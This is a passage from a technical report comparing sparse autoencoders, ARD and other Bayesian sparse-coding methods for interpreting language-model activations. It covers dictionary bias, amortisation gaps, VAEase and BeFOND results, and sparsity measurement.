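When the dictionary is learned, both L1 and per-input ARD can also favor a wrong dictionary that merges features that occur together. Suppose a network represents base64 text (binary data written as characters) with the direction a = (1, 0), and adds b = (0, 1) when the character is a letter. Feature b then occurs only with a, so the activation vectors are a and a + b. The true dictionary, a and b, represents a + b with two coefficients of 1, while a dictionary of a and c = (0.71, 0.71) represents it with one coefficient of 1.41.

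The L1 penalty is lower for the false dictionary because explaining a + b takes a penalty of 1.41 with c alone and 2 with the true pair. The ARD objective, which is also minimized, is lower for the false dictionary too. With λ = 0.01, it is −2.9 with c alone and 2 with the true pair. Counting active features gives the same ranking, so replacing L1 with TopK or JumpReLU doesn't remove the bias toward the false dictionary.

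*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves a general version for L1. In an optimal dictionary, no feature is active only when another is. This explains why a larger autoencoder tends to replace a broad feature such as "base64" with narrower ones such as "letters in base64" and "digits in base64", even though the network might well represent the broad category and its subtypes separately. Trained autoencoders met Dorrell's conditions on their training data, but violated them more often as the data became less similar to it.

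L1 also sets no natural limit on the number of features. Its penalty on an activation vector is lowest when a dictionary column points exactly along that vector, so, as Dorrell shows, widening the dictionary keeps splitting the data until every direction in it has its own feature. The same happens with per-input ARD, because no set of variances gives a lower objective than a single feature along the activation vector y. Dorrell found that the learning problem becomes convex for extremely wide dictionaries, but this takes up to N(N + 1)/2 features for N activation vectors, or about 3 × 10¹⁹ for 8 billion vectors.

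A marginal likelihood that averages over the coefficients under one shared sparse prior can limit the size of the dictionary. *On sparsity and overcompleteness in image models* learns both the degree of sparsity and the dictionary size from natural images, and its best model was very sparse but only modestly overcomplete. ARD limits the dictionary much less when it refits the variances to every input.

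### Training a network to do the inference

A network can be trained to produce the coefficients directly, which avoids the computation needed to infer them separately for each input. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the computation used in training is spread over all later inputs. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines a sparse autoencoder in these terms, as a fast approximation to solving a sparse coding problem for each activation vector.

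He, Xin and Wipf (2017), in *From Bayesian Sparsity to Gated Recurrent Nets*, designed such a network for ARD. They showed that the steps of a per-input ARD algorithm have nearly the same structure as a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes its input repeatedly and uses gates to control what stays in its memory. The coefficients correspond to the memory and the variances to the output.

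He et al. then ran the ARD algorithm on a dictionary of 100 features in 50 dimensions, arranged in 20 groups of five strongly correlated features. Ten groups contained one active feature each. Within a few iterations, the penalty weights had settled near 1 for features in those ten groups and between 8 and 10 for the rest. Identifying the active feature within a group took much longer, and many coefficients had not settled after 50 iterations. They therefore used a network with two layers that can update at different speeds.

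The network trained on random sets of active features and the activation vectors they produced, with a little noise added. It learned to predict which features were active. Its training targets were the true sets, or supports, rather than ARD's answers, so it could learn to do better than ARD. It did better on correlated dictionaries of 100 features in 20 dimensions, averaged over 100,000 trials. ARD found the exact support almost as often, but the network had far more of the true features among its 20 best guesses. L1 and the earlier trained networks were much worse at finding exact supports. *Maximal Sparsity with Deep Networks?* (2016) had already reported a preliminary test in which an ordinary LSTM with 11 steps beat ARD.

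The training procedure needs a known dictionary, though, and a separate network for each one. If the dictionary is still being learned, every update makes the network's training examples out of date. The random supports also match language poorly, because some features in language occur together far more often than others. A variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a variance for every coefficient, avoids both problems by learning directly from the activations.

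### What a one-pass encoder loses

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an ordinary sparse autoencoder cannot recover all sparse coefficients exactly, even when a slower method could. The encoder computes a score for each feature before applying the ReLU. When only one feature is active, no other feature's score can be positive, or the encoder would report a feature that is absent. The score can't be negative either, because scores are linear in the activation vector, so the absent feature's coefficient would come out too small whenever both features were active. The score must therefore be zero for every such pair, which requires the m features to have m independent scores. Linear functions of an activation vector with n entries provide at most n independent scores, so if m is larger than n, some features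 must affect the scores of others.

The theorem concerns exact coefficients and doesn't quantify the loss. O'Neill and colleagues estimated it with synthetic data that had 16 true features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. They matched each learned feature to a true one and averaged the correlations between their coefficients, so a perfect method would score 1. When both the dictionary and the coefficients were unknown, sparse coding, which solves an L1 problem for each input, scored over 10% higher than the autoencoder. Its dictionary was also about 10% closer to the true one.

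They also trained three kinds of encoder on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 features for 768-dimensional activation vectors. To score interpretability, one instance of GPT-4o described each feature and another used the description to predict which examples would activate it.

| Encoder | Normalised error | Average L0 | Features never active | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
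| One pass, as in a standard autoencoder | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| One pass with a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative L1, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The encoder with a hidden layer had a lower error and a lower L0 than the standard one, and its features were easier to interpret. This is some evidence against Bricken and colleagues' worry that a stronger encoder would find features the network does not use, although a feature can be easy to interpret without the network using it. The iterative method is harder to judge because it had the lowest L0 but the highest error. O'Neill and colleagues think they trained it poorly.

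*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic data to test whether replacing an autoencoder's encoder with FISTA, a slower, iterative L1 solver, would improve the coefficients. With the autoencoder's dictionary, FISTA did no better than the encoder, because the learned columns pointed in substantially wrong directions and better coefficients could not correct them. With the true dictionary, FISTA's coefficients had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true ones for up to 10,000 features, and at least 0.83 on combinations of features absent from the training data.

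Learning the dictionary with FISTA from the start worked well on a small scale. With 100 features in 47 dimensions and ten active at a time, the correlation reached about 0.98 from 1,000 training examples. With 10,000 features it fell to about 0.3. On Gemma 2 2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues used the coefficients to classify texts in eight data sets. FISTA was slower than a TopK autoencoder but slightly more accurate, averaging 95.8% against 94.6%. The raw activations, used without a dictionary, gave 95.6%, almost as high as FISTA.

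*Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, which studies dictionaries whose columns have only a few nonzero entries, reports a larger benefit from better inference with the dictionary frozen. In the most compressed version, with seven nonzero entries per column, replacing the encoder with matching pursuit improved preservation of the language model's predictive ability by 0.073 on Qwen2.5-3B and 0.118 on Llama-3.2-1B, on a scale where 1 means full preservation. These results are compatible with those of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, because better coefficients can improve reconstruction even when the dictionary is wrong. The synthetic results matter more for ARD. They suggest that running ARD on a finished autoencoder's dictionary would do little to recover the true features, and that any large benefit would have to come from learning a better dictionary.

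### L1 against Bayesian models with learned factors

The closest classical comparison is *Bayesian and L1 Approaches to Sparse Unsupervised Learning* (Mohamed, Heller and Ghahramani, 2011). Like sparse autoencoders, its models learn a dictionary and a sparse set of coefficients for each data point, but they have no encoder. The paper compares three treatments of the coefficients.

The L1 model finds the single best dictionary and coefficients under an L1 penalty. The Laplace model uses the corresponding prior but averages over the dictionary and coefficients by random sampling. The last model also averages, but uses a spike-and-slab prior. Under this prior, coefficient i is exactly zero with probability 1 − πᵢ (the spike) and otherwise comes from a Gaussian (the slab). The model learns πᵢ and the Gaussian's mean and variance for each feature. A rarely active feature can therefore have large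 coefficients when it is active, which a Laplace prior discourages.

Mohamed and colleagues hid 10% of the entries in each data matrix, fitted the models to the rest and scored their predictions of the hidden entries by root mean squared error and negative log probability. They repeated this with 20 random choices of hidden entries and set the L1 penalties by cross-validation.

| Data | Size | Result |
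|---|---|---|
| Artificial images made from four kinds of block | 36 binary pixels | All did well; spike-and-slab was best |
| Patches of natural scenes | 10,000 patches of 144 pixels | Similar with small dictionaries; spike-and-slab much better with 192 features |
| Animal attributes | 33 × 102, binary | Spike-and-slab best |
| Word counts from newsgroups | 100 × 200, 93% zeros | Spike-and-slab better than L1 |
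| Human genetic variation | 100 × 200, binary | Similar squared error with few features; spike-and-slab much better with many |

The natural scenes are the most relevant data because their dictionary was overcomplete. There the Laplace model also did better than L1, so averaging helped even with the same prior, but switching to spike-and-slab helped much more. On the newsgroup data, L1 shrank the coefficients so strongly that its reconstructions contained too few nonzero word counts. Sampling is slow, but L1 also needs many runs to choose its penalties. The spike-and-slab model still predicted better than L1 when Mohamed and colleagues limited it to the total time L1 had needed.

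None of the models used ARD, and the results apply to it only in part, so the experiments are better evidence for spike-and-slab priors than for ARD. The spike-and-slab prior becomes the Gaussian prior of ARD with shared variances if every πᵢ is 1 and the Gaussians have mean zero. This form of ARD therefore has no spike. The spike lets each input have its own support, and it breaks the rotation symmetry by making the coefficients non-Gaussian. Per-input ARD also has both properties, but it has to fit m variances to each input. The spike-and-slab model needs only three numbers per feature for the whole data set, though it still has to infer which features are active on each input.

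They are also small by the standards of interpretability research, with at most 10,000 data points and dictionaries of a few hundred features. Mohamed and colleagues expected their approach to have difficulty with large data sets. Any dictionary that captures how the entries vary together can predict hidden entries well. In the two-dimensional example, principal components would predict a hidden second entry as well as the true features do if both used Gaussian coefficients, so good predictions are only indirect evidence that a method has found the right directions.

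## Tests on language model activations

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to compare ARD, with shared or per-input variances, to an L1 sparse autoencoder on language model activations. The nearest evidence comes from autoencoders that use parts of ARD. One of these, VAEase, by Lu and colleagues, beat L1, TopK and a log penalty on activations from a Pythia model. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025, revised 2026) examined another, which did much worse than an ordinary TopK autoencoder. Both designs are based on the variational autoencoder, but they treat the noise on unused features differently.

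### How a variational autoencoder drops a feature

The encoder of an ordinary sparse autoencoder computes one coefficient per feature. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder instead computes a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each feature, and the coefficient is a random draw from the Gaussian with those parameters. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from these noisy coefficients.

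The training loss has two main parts. One is the expected reconstruction error divided by the noise variance λ, which the VAE can learn from the data. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far each coefficient's distribution is from its prior, a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one. With a linear decoder, twice the loss on one activation vector is, apart from a constant,

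n log λ + (‖y − Φμ‖² + Σ σᵢ²‖φᵢ‖²)/λ + Σ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − log σᵢ² − 1).

The term σᵢ²‖φᵢ‖² is the error that the noise on feature i adds to the reconstruction. Training can reduce this error by shrinking σᵢ, which increases −log σᵢ², or by shrinking the column φᵢ. If the column is zero, the noise has no effect on the reconstruction. The rest of the loss is then lowest at μᵢ = 0 and σᵢ = 1, so an unused feature is pure noise. *Hidden Talents of the Variational Autoencoder* (2017) points out that this makes the means exactly zero, although a squared penalty like μᵢ² normally shrinks values without making them exactly zero.

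ARD with shared variances does almost the same thing. Choosing the best μ and σ for a given dictionary reduces the VAE loss to

n log λ + Σ log(1 + ‖φᵢ‖²/λ) + yᵀ(λI + ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y.

As in Bayesian PCA, every coefficient has a variance of one, so the squared column length takes the place of ARD's variance. The VAE's cost has the same last term as the ARD cost, but its first two terms replace ARD's log|λI + ΦΦᵀ|. The two are equal if the columns are orthogonal. Otherwise the VAE's terms are larger, because its encoder treats the coefficients as independent given y. For the features (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) from the earlier dictionary, each with a variance of 24 and with λ = 1, the VAE's terms come to 6.4 and ARD's to 4.5.

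So the VAE, unlike ARD, doesn't reduce the penalty on a feature that overlaps with an active one. The VAE also favours orthogonal columns, so it selects among rotated dictionaries that ARD doesn't distinguish, but the one it selects may not contain the true features. *Hidden Talents of the Variational Autoencoder* finds that, for a linear decoder, the minima are at the principal components, with a separate minimum for each way of assigning them to columns.

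### Why the active features never change

The VAE loss is lowest when σᵢ² = λ/(λ + ‖φᵢ‖²). This value does not depend on y, so a feature with a nonzero column has the same noise level on every input, even on inputs where the feature contributes nothing.

The table shows why. It gives how much a feature adds to the loss on an input where it is not needed, so μᵢ = 0. The feature's column has length one, and λ = 0.01.

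| Noise on the feature | Cost in a VAE | Cost in VAEase |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 100 | 0 |
| σ = 0.1 | 4.6 | 4.4 |

In a VAE, setting a feature's σ to 1 for a single input greatly increases the loss, because the feature's decoder column is still there and passes the noise on to the reconstruction. Keeping σ small increases the loss much less, so the feature stays available on every input. The only way to turn the feature off without greatly increasing the loss is to remove its column, which produces fixed sparsity, where the feature is off for the whole data set.

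A more complex decoder could in principle avoid this by using a few always-active coefficients to indicate which of the others matter. Lu and colleagues argue that this would be hard to learn and prone to overfitting, since a powerful enough decoder can reconstruct a finite training set from a single coefficient. Adding a self-attention layer before the dictionary doesn't help either, because the layer's output sets the amount of each dictionary feature and no penalty acts on that output. Those amounts need not be sparse even if the coefficients entering the layer are.

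### The gate in VAEase

VAEase multiplies each sampled coefficient by 1 − σᵢ before it reaches the decoder, so the decoder receives exactly zero when σᵢ is 1 and an almost unchanged coefficient when σᵢ is close to 0. The noise term in the loss becomes σᵢ²(1 − σᵢ)²‖φᵢ‖²/λ, which is zero when σᵢ is 0 or 1. A feature can therefore be off for one input without adding to this term, and its column remains available for other inputs. The change adds no parameters to the VAE.

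As λ shrinks, each active feature adds about log(1/λ) to the loss, almost regardless of its strength, so the loss approximately counts active features. Per-input ARD behaves the same way at low noise.

The gate has to be this restrictive. If the decoder also received σ as an input, the encoder could pass information about y through σ and leave the coefficients unused. The KL term would do little to stop this and would not make σ sparse.

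Lu and colleagues proved that, as λ goes to zero, the global minima of VAEase reconstruct data that lie on several low-dimensional surfaces almost perfectly, and the number of active coefficients on nearly every point equals the dimension of its surface. This requires the autoencoder to have at least as many coefficients as the sum of the surfaces' dimensions. For some data sets of this kind, the global minima of an ordinary VAE use the wrong number of active coefficients.

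Lu and colleagues also compared local minima in a simple case with one activation vector and n orthogonal features whose directions are known but whose lengths are not. VAEase has a single minimum, apart from sign flips, while a sparse autoencoder can have 2ⁿ, even with an L1 penalty. L1 is convex when the column lengths are fixed, but they penalise the squared column lengths instead of fixing them. A feature's contribution c to the reconstruction is its coefficient times its column length, and the smallest total penalty for a given c is proportional to |c|^(2/3), which is not convex.

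The same calculation applies to their L1 baseline on a whole data set, with c replaced by the average size of the feature's contribution. Doubling that average multiplies the penalty by about 1.6, whereas the penalty would double if the columns had fixed length. Their baseline therefore tends somewhat more than a standard L1 autoencoder to concentrate on a few features across the data set.

### Recovering known dimensions

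One of the two synthetic tests used the three four-dimensional subspaces described at the start of this report. The other used four curved surfaces in 100 dimensions, which Lu and colleagues made by passing random noise through small neural networks. All the methods reconstructed the points almost perfectly.

| Method | Curved surfaces (true: 5, 5, 10, 10) | Linear subspaces (true: 4, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
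| VAEase | 5, 5, 11, 11 | 5, 4, 4 |
| TopK | 10, 12, 18, 19 | 10, 10, 7 |
| VAE | 17, 21, 20, 19 | 13, 13, 13 |
| Log penalty | 15, 28, 39, 31 | 8, 8, 8 |
| L1 | 20, 26, 39, 29 | 10, 11, 8 |

With k set to 4, TopK can use at most four nonzero coefficients for each point. Its count on the linear subspaces can be higher because Lu and colleagues averaged the size of each coefficient over all the test points in a subspace before counting. A method that uses four features for each point but ten across the subspace therefore gets a count of ten. Likewise, the counts of 8 to 11 for L1 mean that it did not use the same four features throughout a subspace, not that it needed 8 to 11 features for each point. VAEase came close to using the same four throughout.

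With an L1 penalty, the number of directions found in a subspace may not settle at a fixed value, because with more directions a method can place one closer to each point and lower the sum of absolute coefficients. L1 splits features as a dictionary grows for the same reason.

### Results on Pythia activations

Lu and colleagues ran Pile-10k, a small and varied collection of text, through a Pythia model and recorded 2,098,176 activation vectors with 512 entries each. They used a linear decoder and an encoder with one layer, apart from the additional output for σ. They repeated the test on 200,000 Yelp reviews, which another language model had embedded as vectors with 768 entries each. Here the number of active features is an average over individual test inputs, so it is closer to L0 than in the synthetic tests.

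| Method | Pythia error | Pythia active features | Review error | Review active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 46.2 | 38.2 | 0.224 | 61.9 |
| Log penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 | 0.230 | 56.0 |
| TopK | 45.1 | 30.0 | 0.217 | 30.0 |
| VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 | 0.277 | 90.0 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 | 0.187 | 16.7 |

On the Pythia activations, VAEase had 15% less error than L1 and used 41% fewer active features. It also did better than TopK on both measures. The plain VAE did worst, as expected if different texts need different features.

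Lu and colleagues tuned the L1 and log penalties so that their errors roughly matched the plain VAE's, not VAEase's. This probably doesn't bias the comparison toward VAEase. Cunningham and colleagues found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and error as they varied the L1 weight, so reducing L1's error to 39.5 would presumably take more than 38 active features. They also found no bend in the curve that would identify the right setting. With only one setting per method, we can't tell whether the VAEase and L1 curves cross elsewhere.

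On the Pythia activations, the log penalty left 20 more features active than L1 did and reduced the error by only 2%, even though it approximates L0 more closely. On the review embeddings and two sets of images, it used slightly fewer features than L1. Lu and colleagues note that closer approximations to L0 are harder to optimise, and poor local minima may explain the Pythia result, but they did not test this.

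TopK came closest to VAEase. On pictures of clothing, it had a slightly lower error (8.11 against 8.39) but used more features (15 against 12.4). On handwritten digits, it used almost the same number of features but had a somewhat higher error. Lu and colleagues suspect that a fixed k hurts TopK's performance on text, where some inputs need more features than others. The comparison didn't include BatchTopK or JumpReLU, which don't fix the number of features per input.

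### What the VAEase result implies for ARD

The Pythia experiment used 300 features for activation vectors with 512 entries, so the dictionary was not overcomplete. Unless some of the features are linearly dependent, each reconstruction corresponds to exactly one set of coefficients. ARD has a proven advantage when several sets of overlapping features fit the same activation vector, which then cannot happen. VAEase may have learned a better dictionary or a better trade-off between error and sparsity, but the experiment doesn't test whether it chooses better among sets of features that fit the same vector.

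The counts are also not quite comparable, because a feature is active in the VAE and VAEase if its σ is small, and in the other methods if its coefficient is large. In both cases, an automatic threshold separates active from inactive features. On the digit images, the log penalty produced a clear gap between large and small coefficients, but L1 did not, so L1's count depends heavily on the threshold. Lu and colleagues checked the counts on the clothing images by removing coefficients one after another. VAEase's error stayed flat until only a few were left, so the features it counted as inactive were dispensable.

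Lu and colleagues did not interpret any of the features. They say that explaining language models was outside their scope and that they used the activations as an example of complex data. They argue that representations with fewer active dimensions are easier to explain, but *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, warns that a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction may not make features more interpretable. The only evidence about the features' meaning comes from the clothing images. On average, the sets of active features differed by 2.1 features for two images from different classes and by 0.7 for two from the same class, although training had not used the class labels.

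VAEase also differs from ARD in its prior and its loss. ARD learns the prior variance of each coefficient, while VAEase fixes it at one. In VAEase, σ, the encoder's uncertainty about a coefficient given y, varies between inputs. Because the gate depends on the same activation vector that the decoder rebuilds, the VAEase loss is no longer a bound on a marginal likelihood, the quantity that ARD maximises. The experiment is therefore evidence that noise and a learned gate can improve on L1. It supports ARD only to the extent that ARD works in the same way.

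### Noise before TopK selection

The variational autoencoder that Baker and Li studied keeps the k largest coefficients after sampling. Baker, Li and colleagues (2025), who first reported on the project, expected the KL term and the sampling to push features apart and make them easier to interpret. They found that interpretability did not improve and performance was worse, and Baker and Li later worked out why.

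Public implementations of this autoencoder fix every σ at one and do not sample in that mode. The KL term then reduces to ½ Σ μᵢ², so the model is a TopK autoencoder with a squared (L2) penalty on the encoder's outputs. Baker and Li confirmed this by giving both models the same weights and comparing their losses, which agreed to within three parts in ten million.

The trained models still differed at first, which Baker and Li traced to five implementation details, including the decoder's initial scale and the distribution of its random starting weights. With all five matched, the shares of the activations' variance that the two models explained differed by 0.0003, too little to distinguish the models with 13 training runs of each.

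A squared penalty does not encourage the use of fewer features, because it is lower when features share a contribution. If one feature contributes an amount c, the penalty is proportional to c². If two features with the same direction contribute c/2 each, the total penalty is proportional to c²/2. Only the TopK step keeps the code sparse.

Baker and Li used 512-entry activation vectors from a one-layer language model, with a dictionary of 2,048 features and k = 256. When they let the model learn σ and sample, reconstruction collapsed.

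| Model | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 0.900 |
| Variational, no sampling, full KL weight | 0.889 |
| Variational, sampling, KL weight 0.0001 | 0.329 |
| Variational, sampling, no KL term | 0.351 |

Removing the KL term recovered only 3.9% of the loss, so nearly all the damage came from sampling.

The noise enters before the selection and changes which features TopK keeps. In an ordinary trained TopK autoencoder, the typical gap between the last score kept and the first one dropped was 0.0001, while the smallest noise the variational code allows has a standard deviation of about 0.05. The noise did more than swap features with nearly equal scores, which would do little harm. In one model with a starting noise of 0.22, 71% of the features selected on a sampled pass were not among the 256 with the largest means, and 24% had a mean of zero. Two passes over the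 same token shared only about 50 of their 256 features, while two random selections would share 32.

The VAE and TopK parts of the design conflict. A VAE fills unused coefficients with noise of standard deviation one and relies on empty decoder columns to block it, but TopK counts a feature as present whenever its value is large. If all 2,048 scores were pure noise, about 93 would lie more than two standard deviations from zero, and TopK would rank those first. VAEase avoids this problem because its gate removes an unused feature's noise before it reaches the decoder.

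Reducing the starting noise from 0.61 to 0.05 raised the explained variance from 0.25 to 0.75, which was still too low. The two selections also became more alike at every step. BatchTopK behaved similarly. JumpReLU failed in a different way. At high noise, it missed its target of 256 active features, with L0 ranging from 122 to 331. When L0 stayed near the target, its selections were fairly stable, but it explained at most 0.785 of the variance, compared with 0.921 without noise. Unstable selection therefore can't explain all the harm caused by sampling.

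None of this tests ARD. A standard normal prior gives every feature the same variance on every input, so the model cannot learn a variance or shrink one to zero. In a plain VAE, the column lengths can stand in for the variances, but not if training fixes every column's length at one, as Baker and Li assume in their analysis of the squared penalty. The researcher also sets the number of active features through k, whereas ARD would infer that number from the data given λ. ARD averages over the coefficients with an exact formula instead of sampling them, so running it twice on the same activation vector from the same starting point gives the same features.

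Baker and Li tested one layer of one small model, with an unusually high k equal to half the number of entries in the activation vector. They suggest adding noise to the selection decision itself, or using a prior with some of its mass at exactly zero, such as the spike-and-slab prior.

### Randomness in the choice of features

Two studies from 2026 follow these suggestions, though neither uses ARD. *Probabilistic TopK Sparse Autoencoder for Interpreting the Activations of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each feature a random gate that is nearly on or nearly off. On GPT-2 and Qwen3, this gave better trade-offs than the baselines when few features were active, and it kept more of the dictionary in use. TopK can thus benefit from randomness if it acts on the gate rather than on the values that TopK ranks.

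In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) remove both TopK and the encoder. In their model, BeFOND, every feature is either on or off, and the model learns how often each feature is on. For each activation vector, it starts from these frequencies and repeatedly updates the probability that each feature is on. This comes close to a spike-and-slab prior in which the slab is a single value. BeFOND has no per-coefficient variances.

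Unlike VAEase, BeFOND has results for overcomplete dictionaries. Vafaii and colleagues trained it on 50 million tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 to 524,288 features for vectors of 2,304 entries. One test measured how accurately a single feature could classify texts, averaged over 113 tasks. Another, RAVEL, tested whether researchers could change one attribute that the language model represents without changing others. The table gives the results for the largest dictionaries.

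| Method | Single-feature accuracy | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Best TopK-type autoencoder on the same data | 0.774 | 0.748 |
| Gemma Scope (JumpReLU, 8 billion tokens) | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Mean-field variational baseline | 0.751 | 0.685 |

The gain in accuracy is small, and the methods differed less when the classifier could use five features. The gain on RAVEL is larger and appeared at every dictionary size. Gemma Scope is harder to compare with the other methods because it used the original activations, while they used whitened ones, which have been rescaled to vary equally in all directions.

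The last row of the table, the mean-field baseline, matters most for ARD. Like BeFOND, it works with probabilities over coefficients and refines them for each input, but it did worse than the TopK-type autoencoders. It differs from BeFOND in how it optimises the coefficients and the dictionary, so averaging over coefficients alone does not explain BeFOND's results.

In synthetic data with known features, Vafaii and colleagues removed the part of BeFOND that lets overlapping features suppress each other. Without it, dictionary recovery fell as the overlap increased. ARD and the Lasso both have a similar mechanism, since whether they keep a feature depends on what the other features leave unexplained. Vafaii and colleagues did not include an L1 baseline, so the experiment supports iterative inference in general more than a Bayesian version of it.

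### Three possible sources of gain

If ARD beat an L1 autoencoder on language model activations, the gain could come from non-convexity, averaging over the coefficients, or learned variances. The methods in this section combine these in different ways.

| Method | Non-convex sparsity | Averages over coefficients | Learned variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard L1 autoencoder | No | No | No |
| Log penalty, TopK, JumpReLU | Yes | No | No |
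| TopK with fixed σ | Yes | No | No |
| TopK with sampling | Yes | Yes | Encoder's σ only |
| Plain VAE | Yes, but fixed | Yes | Encoder's σ, and column lengths |
| VAEase | Yes | Yes | Encoder's σ, and column lengths |
| Per-input ARD | Yes | Yes | One prior variance per feature and input |

Non-convex methods shrink strong features less than L1 does, and they don't have to be Bayesian. The Pythia results for these methods are mixed. TopK did better than L1 on both error and sparsity, but the log penalty used far more features. Stronger evidence that non-convex methods help comes from the many comparisons of L1 with TopK and JumpReLU in other work.

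Ordinary sparse autoencoders approximate the single most probable set of coefficients under a fixed prior, as *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* shows, and do no averaging. Averaging alone was not enough in any of the studies here. The plain VAE averages, but it had the most active features on the Pythia activations. TopK with sampling also averages, and it lost most of its reconstruction accuracy. VAEase, which adds a gate to the same kind of averaging, did succeed, so its advantage over the plain VAE comes from the gate.

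No experiment isolates the effect of learned prior variances, and in ARD it can't be separated cleanly from the effect of averaging over the coefficients. Averaging with the same fixed variance for every feature gives ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients but almost never makes one exactly zero. Learning the variances without averaging, by choosing the most probable coefficients and variances together, would add xᵢ²/γᵢ + log γᵢ to the cost for each feature i. This term falls without limit as both xᵢ and γᵢ approach zero, so the method could discard any feature, however useful. Averaging prevents this by replacing the sum of log γᵢ with log|Σ|, which stays finite. Wipf and Nagarajan proved that combining averaging with learned variances is equivalent to using a particular non-convex penalty. The part of this penalty that a log penalty can't reproduce is its dependence on the dictionary.

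A small experiment could test whether ARD's dictionary-dependent penalty gives sparser coefficients than a log penalty. Researchers could take an overcomplete dictionary from a trained JumpReLU autoencoder and compute coefficients for a few thousand activation vectors with two reweighted L1 algorithms, one using log-penalty weights and the other using ARD weights. Both penalties are non-convex and both algorithms start from the Lasso, so a consistent difference in L0 at several matched levels of error would suggest that the dictionary-dependent penalty was the cause. Repeating the comparison on synthetic activations would show whether the sparser coefficients were also the correct ones. Neither comparison would show whether ARD can learn a better dictionary, though Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments suggest that the larger gains are likely to come from dictionary learning.

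## When the true features are not known to be sparse

Sparse coefficients, which counted as a success in the comparisons so far, are a success only if the network's own features are sparse, meaning that each one is active on few inputs. Nobody has established this for language models. ARD and L1 both return sparse coefficients even when every feature is always active.

### Sparse coefficients from dense features

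The following calculation is original. Suppose a layer has 512 dimensions and 512 known orthogonal, unit-length features, all active on every input. Each coefficient comes from a Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation three times that of the noise. In units of the noise standard deviation, the component of an activation vector along each feature then has a standard deviation of √(9 + 1), or about 3.2. Per-input ARD sets a coefficient to zero if the magnitude of this component is below 1. The L1 penalty in this example uses a threshold of 3 instead.

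| Method | Coefficients set to zero | Average L0 (true value: 512) |
|---|---|---|
| Per-input ARD | 25% | 385 |
| L1, threshold at three noise standard deviations | 66% | 175 |
| ARD with shared variances, many inputs | 0% | 512 |

A TopK autoencoder with k = 32 would produce 32 active features on the same data, so a sparse code is not evidence that the underlying features are sparse. It is also not evidence that the directions are right, because these activation vectors vary equally in every direction, and any other 512 orthogonal directions would give the same percentages.

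Shared-variance ARD keeps all the features because the best variance for each is nine times the noise variance, well above zero. It would fit the same variance to a feature that is active on one input in ten and has a standard deviation of 9.5 when active, so it keeps both kinds of feature and doesn't distinguish between them.

### More features than dimensions, without sparsity

If the dictionary is known, ARD may not need sparsity. In the 2011 paper on structured dictionaries, Wipf proved that ARD with shared variances can recover the length of each feature's row of coefficients across all the inputs. It can do this for more features than there are dimensions, even if every feature is active on every input. The proof assumes that there is no noise and that the coefficients of different features are uncorrelated across inputs.

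If the coefficients are uncorrelated, the average of yyᵀ equals ΦΓΦᵀ, a symmetric matrix with n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries. Each entry gives one linear equation for the m unknown variances, so the solution is usually unique when m is below n(n + 1)/2, which is 131,328 for a layer with 512 dimensions.

If three features from the earlier two-dimensional dictionary, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), are active on every input with variances of 4, 9 and 25, the average of yyᵀ has rows (13, 12) and (12, 25). Only the third feature contributes to the off-diagonal entry, by 0.48 times its variance, so its variance must be 12/0.48 = 25. The other two entries then give 4 and 9. Adding the fourth feature, (0.8, 0.6), makes four unknowns for three equations, so the solution is no longer unique. For example, variances of 1.2, 11.8, 15 and 10 fit just as well.

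A search for the smallest set of features would fail here even with only three candidates, because any two of them can reproduce every vector in the plane. ARD succeeds because it also uses how the entries of y vary together. However, it finds only how large each feature's coefficients are over the data set, and a single vector y still has infinitely many exact fits. Wipf reports locating 500 active sources in a brain-imaging problem with 1,000 candidate features and 100 dimensions, where the limit is 5,050.

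Neither condition is likely to hold for a language model. The dictionary is unknown, and shared-variance ARD can't learn it because rotated dictionaries fit equally well. The coefficients are also probably correlated. Coefficients that can't be negative have positive averages, which can be removed by subtracting the average activation vector, but features that tend to occur together are harder to handle. Suppose only (1, 0) and (0, 1) are active, with variances of 4 and 9 and a correlation of 0.4. The covariance matrix then has rows (4, 2.4) and (2.4, 9), and ARD fits the off-diagonal entry by giving a variance of 5 to (0.6, 0.8), which is never active.

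Costa and Tolooshams (2026) note in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that recovery theory for sparse autoencoders typically assumes independent coefficients and a dictionary with low coherence. They argue that overlap between two features matters only to the extent that the features are active together, and cite work suggesting that networks may use overlap between correlated concepts constructively. If so, the correlations that break Wipf's condition may be part of how the network arranges its features.

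### Evidence that activations are sparse

In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) made an early attempt to measure sparsity directly. They learned a dictionary with an L1 penalty, then divided the average sum of the coefficients by the average size of the largest one. Coefficients of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 count as 1.6 active features by this measure, so many tiny coefficients do not inflate the result. A second measure added a penalty for reconstruction error.

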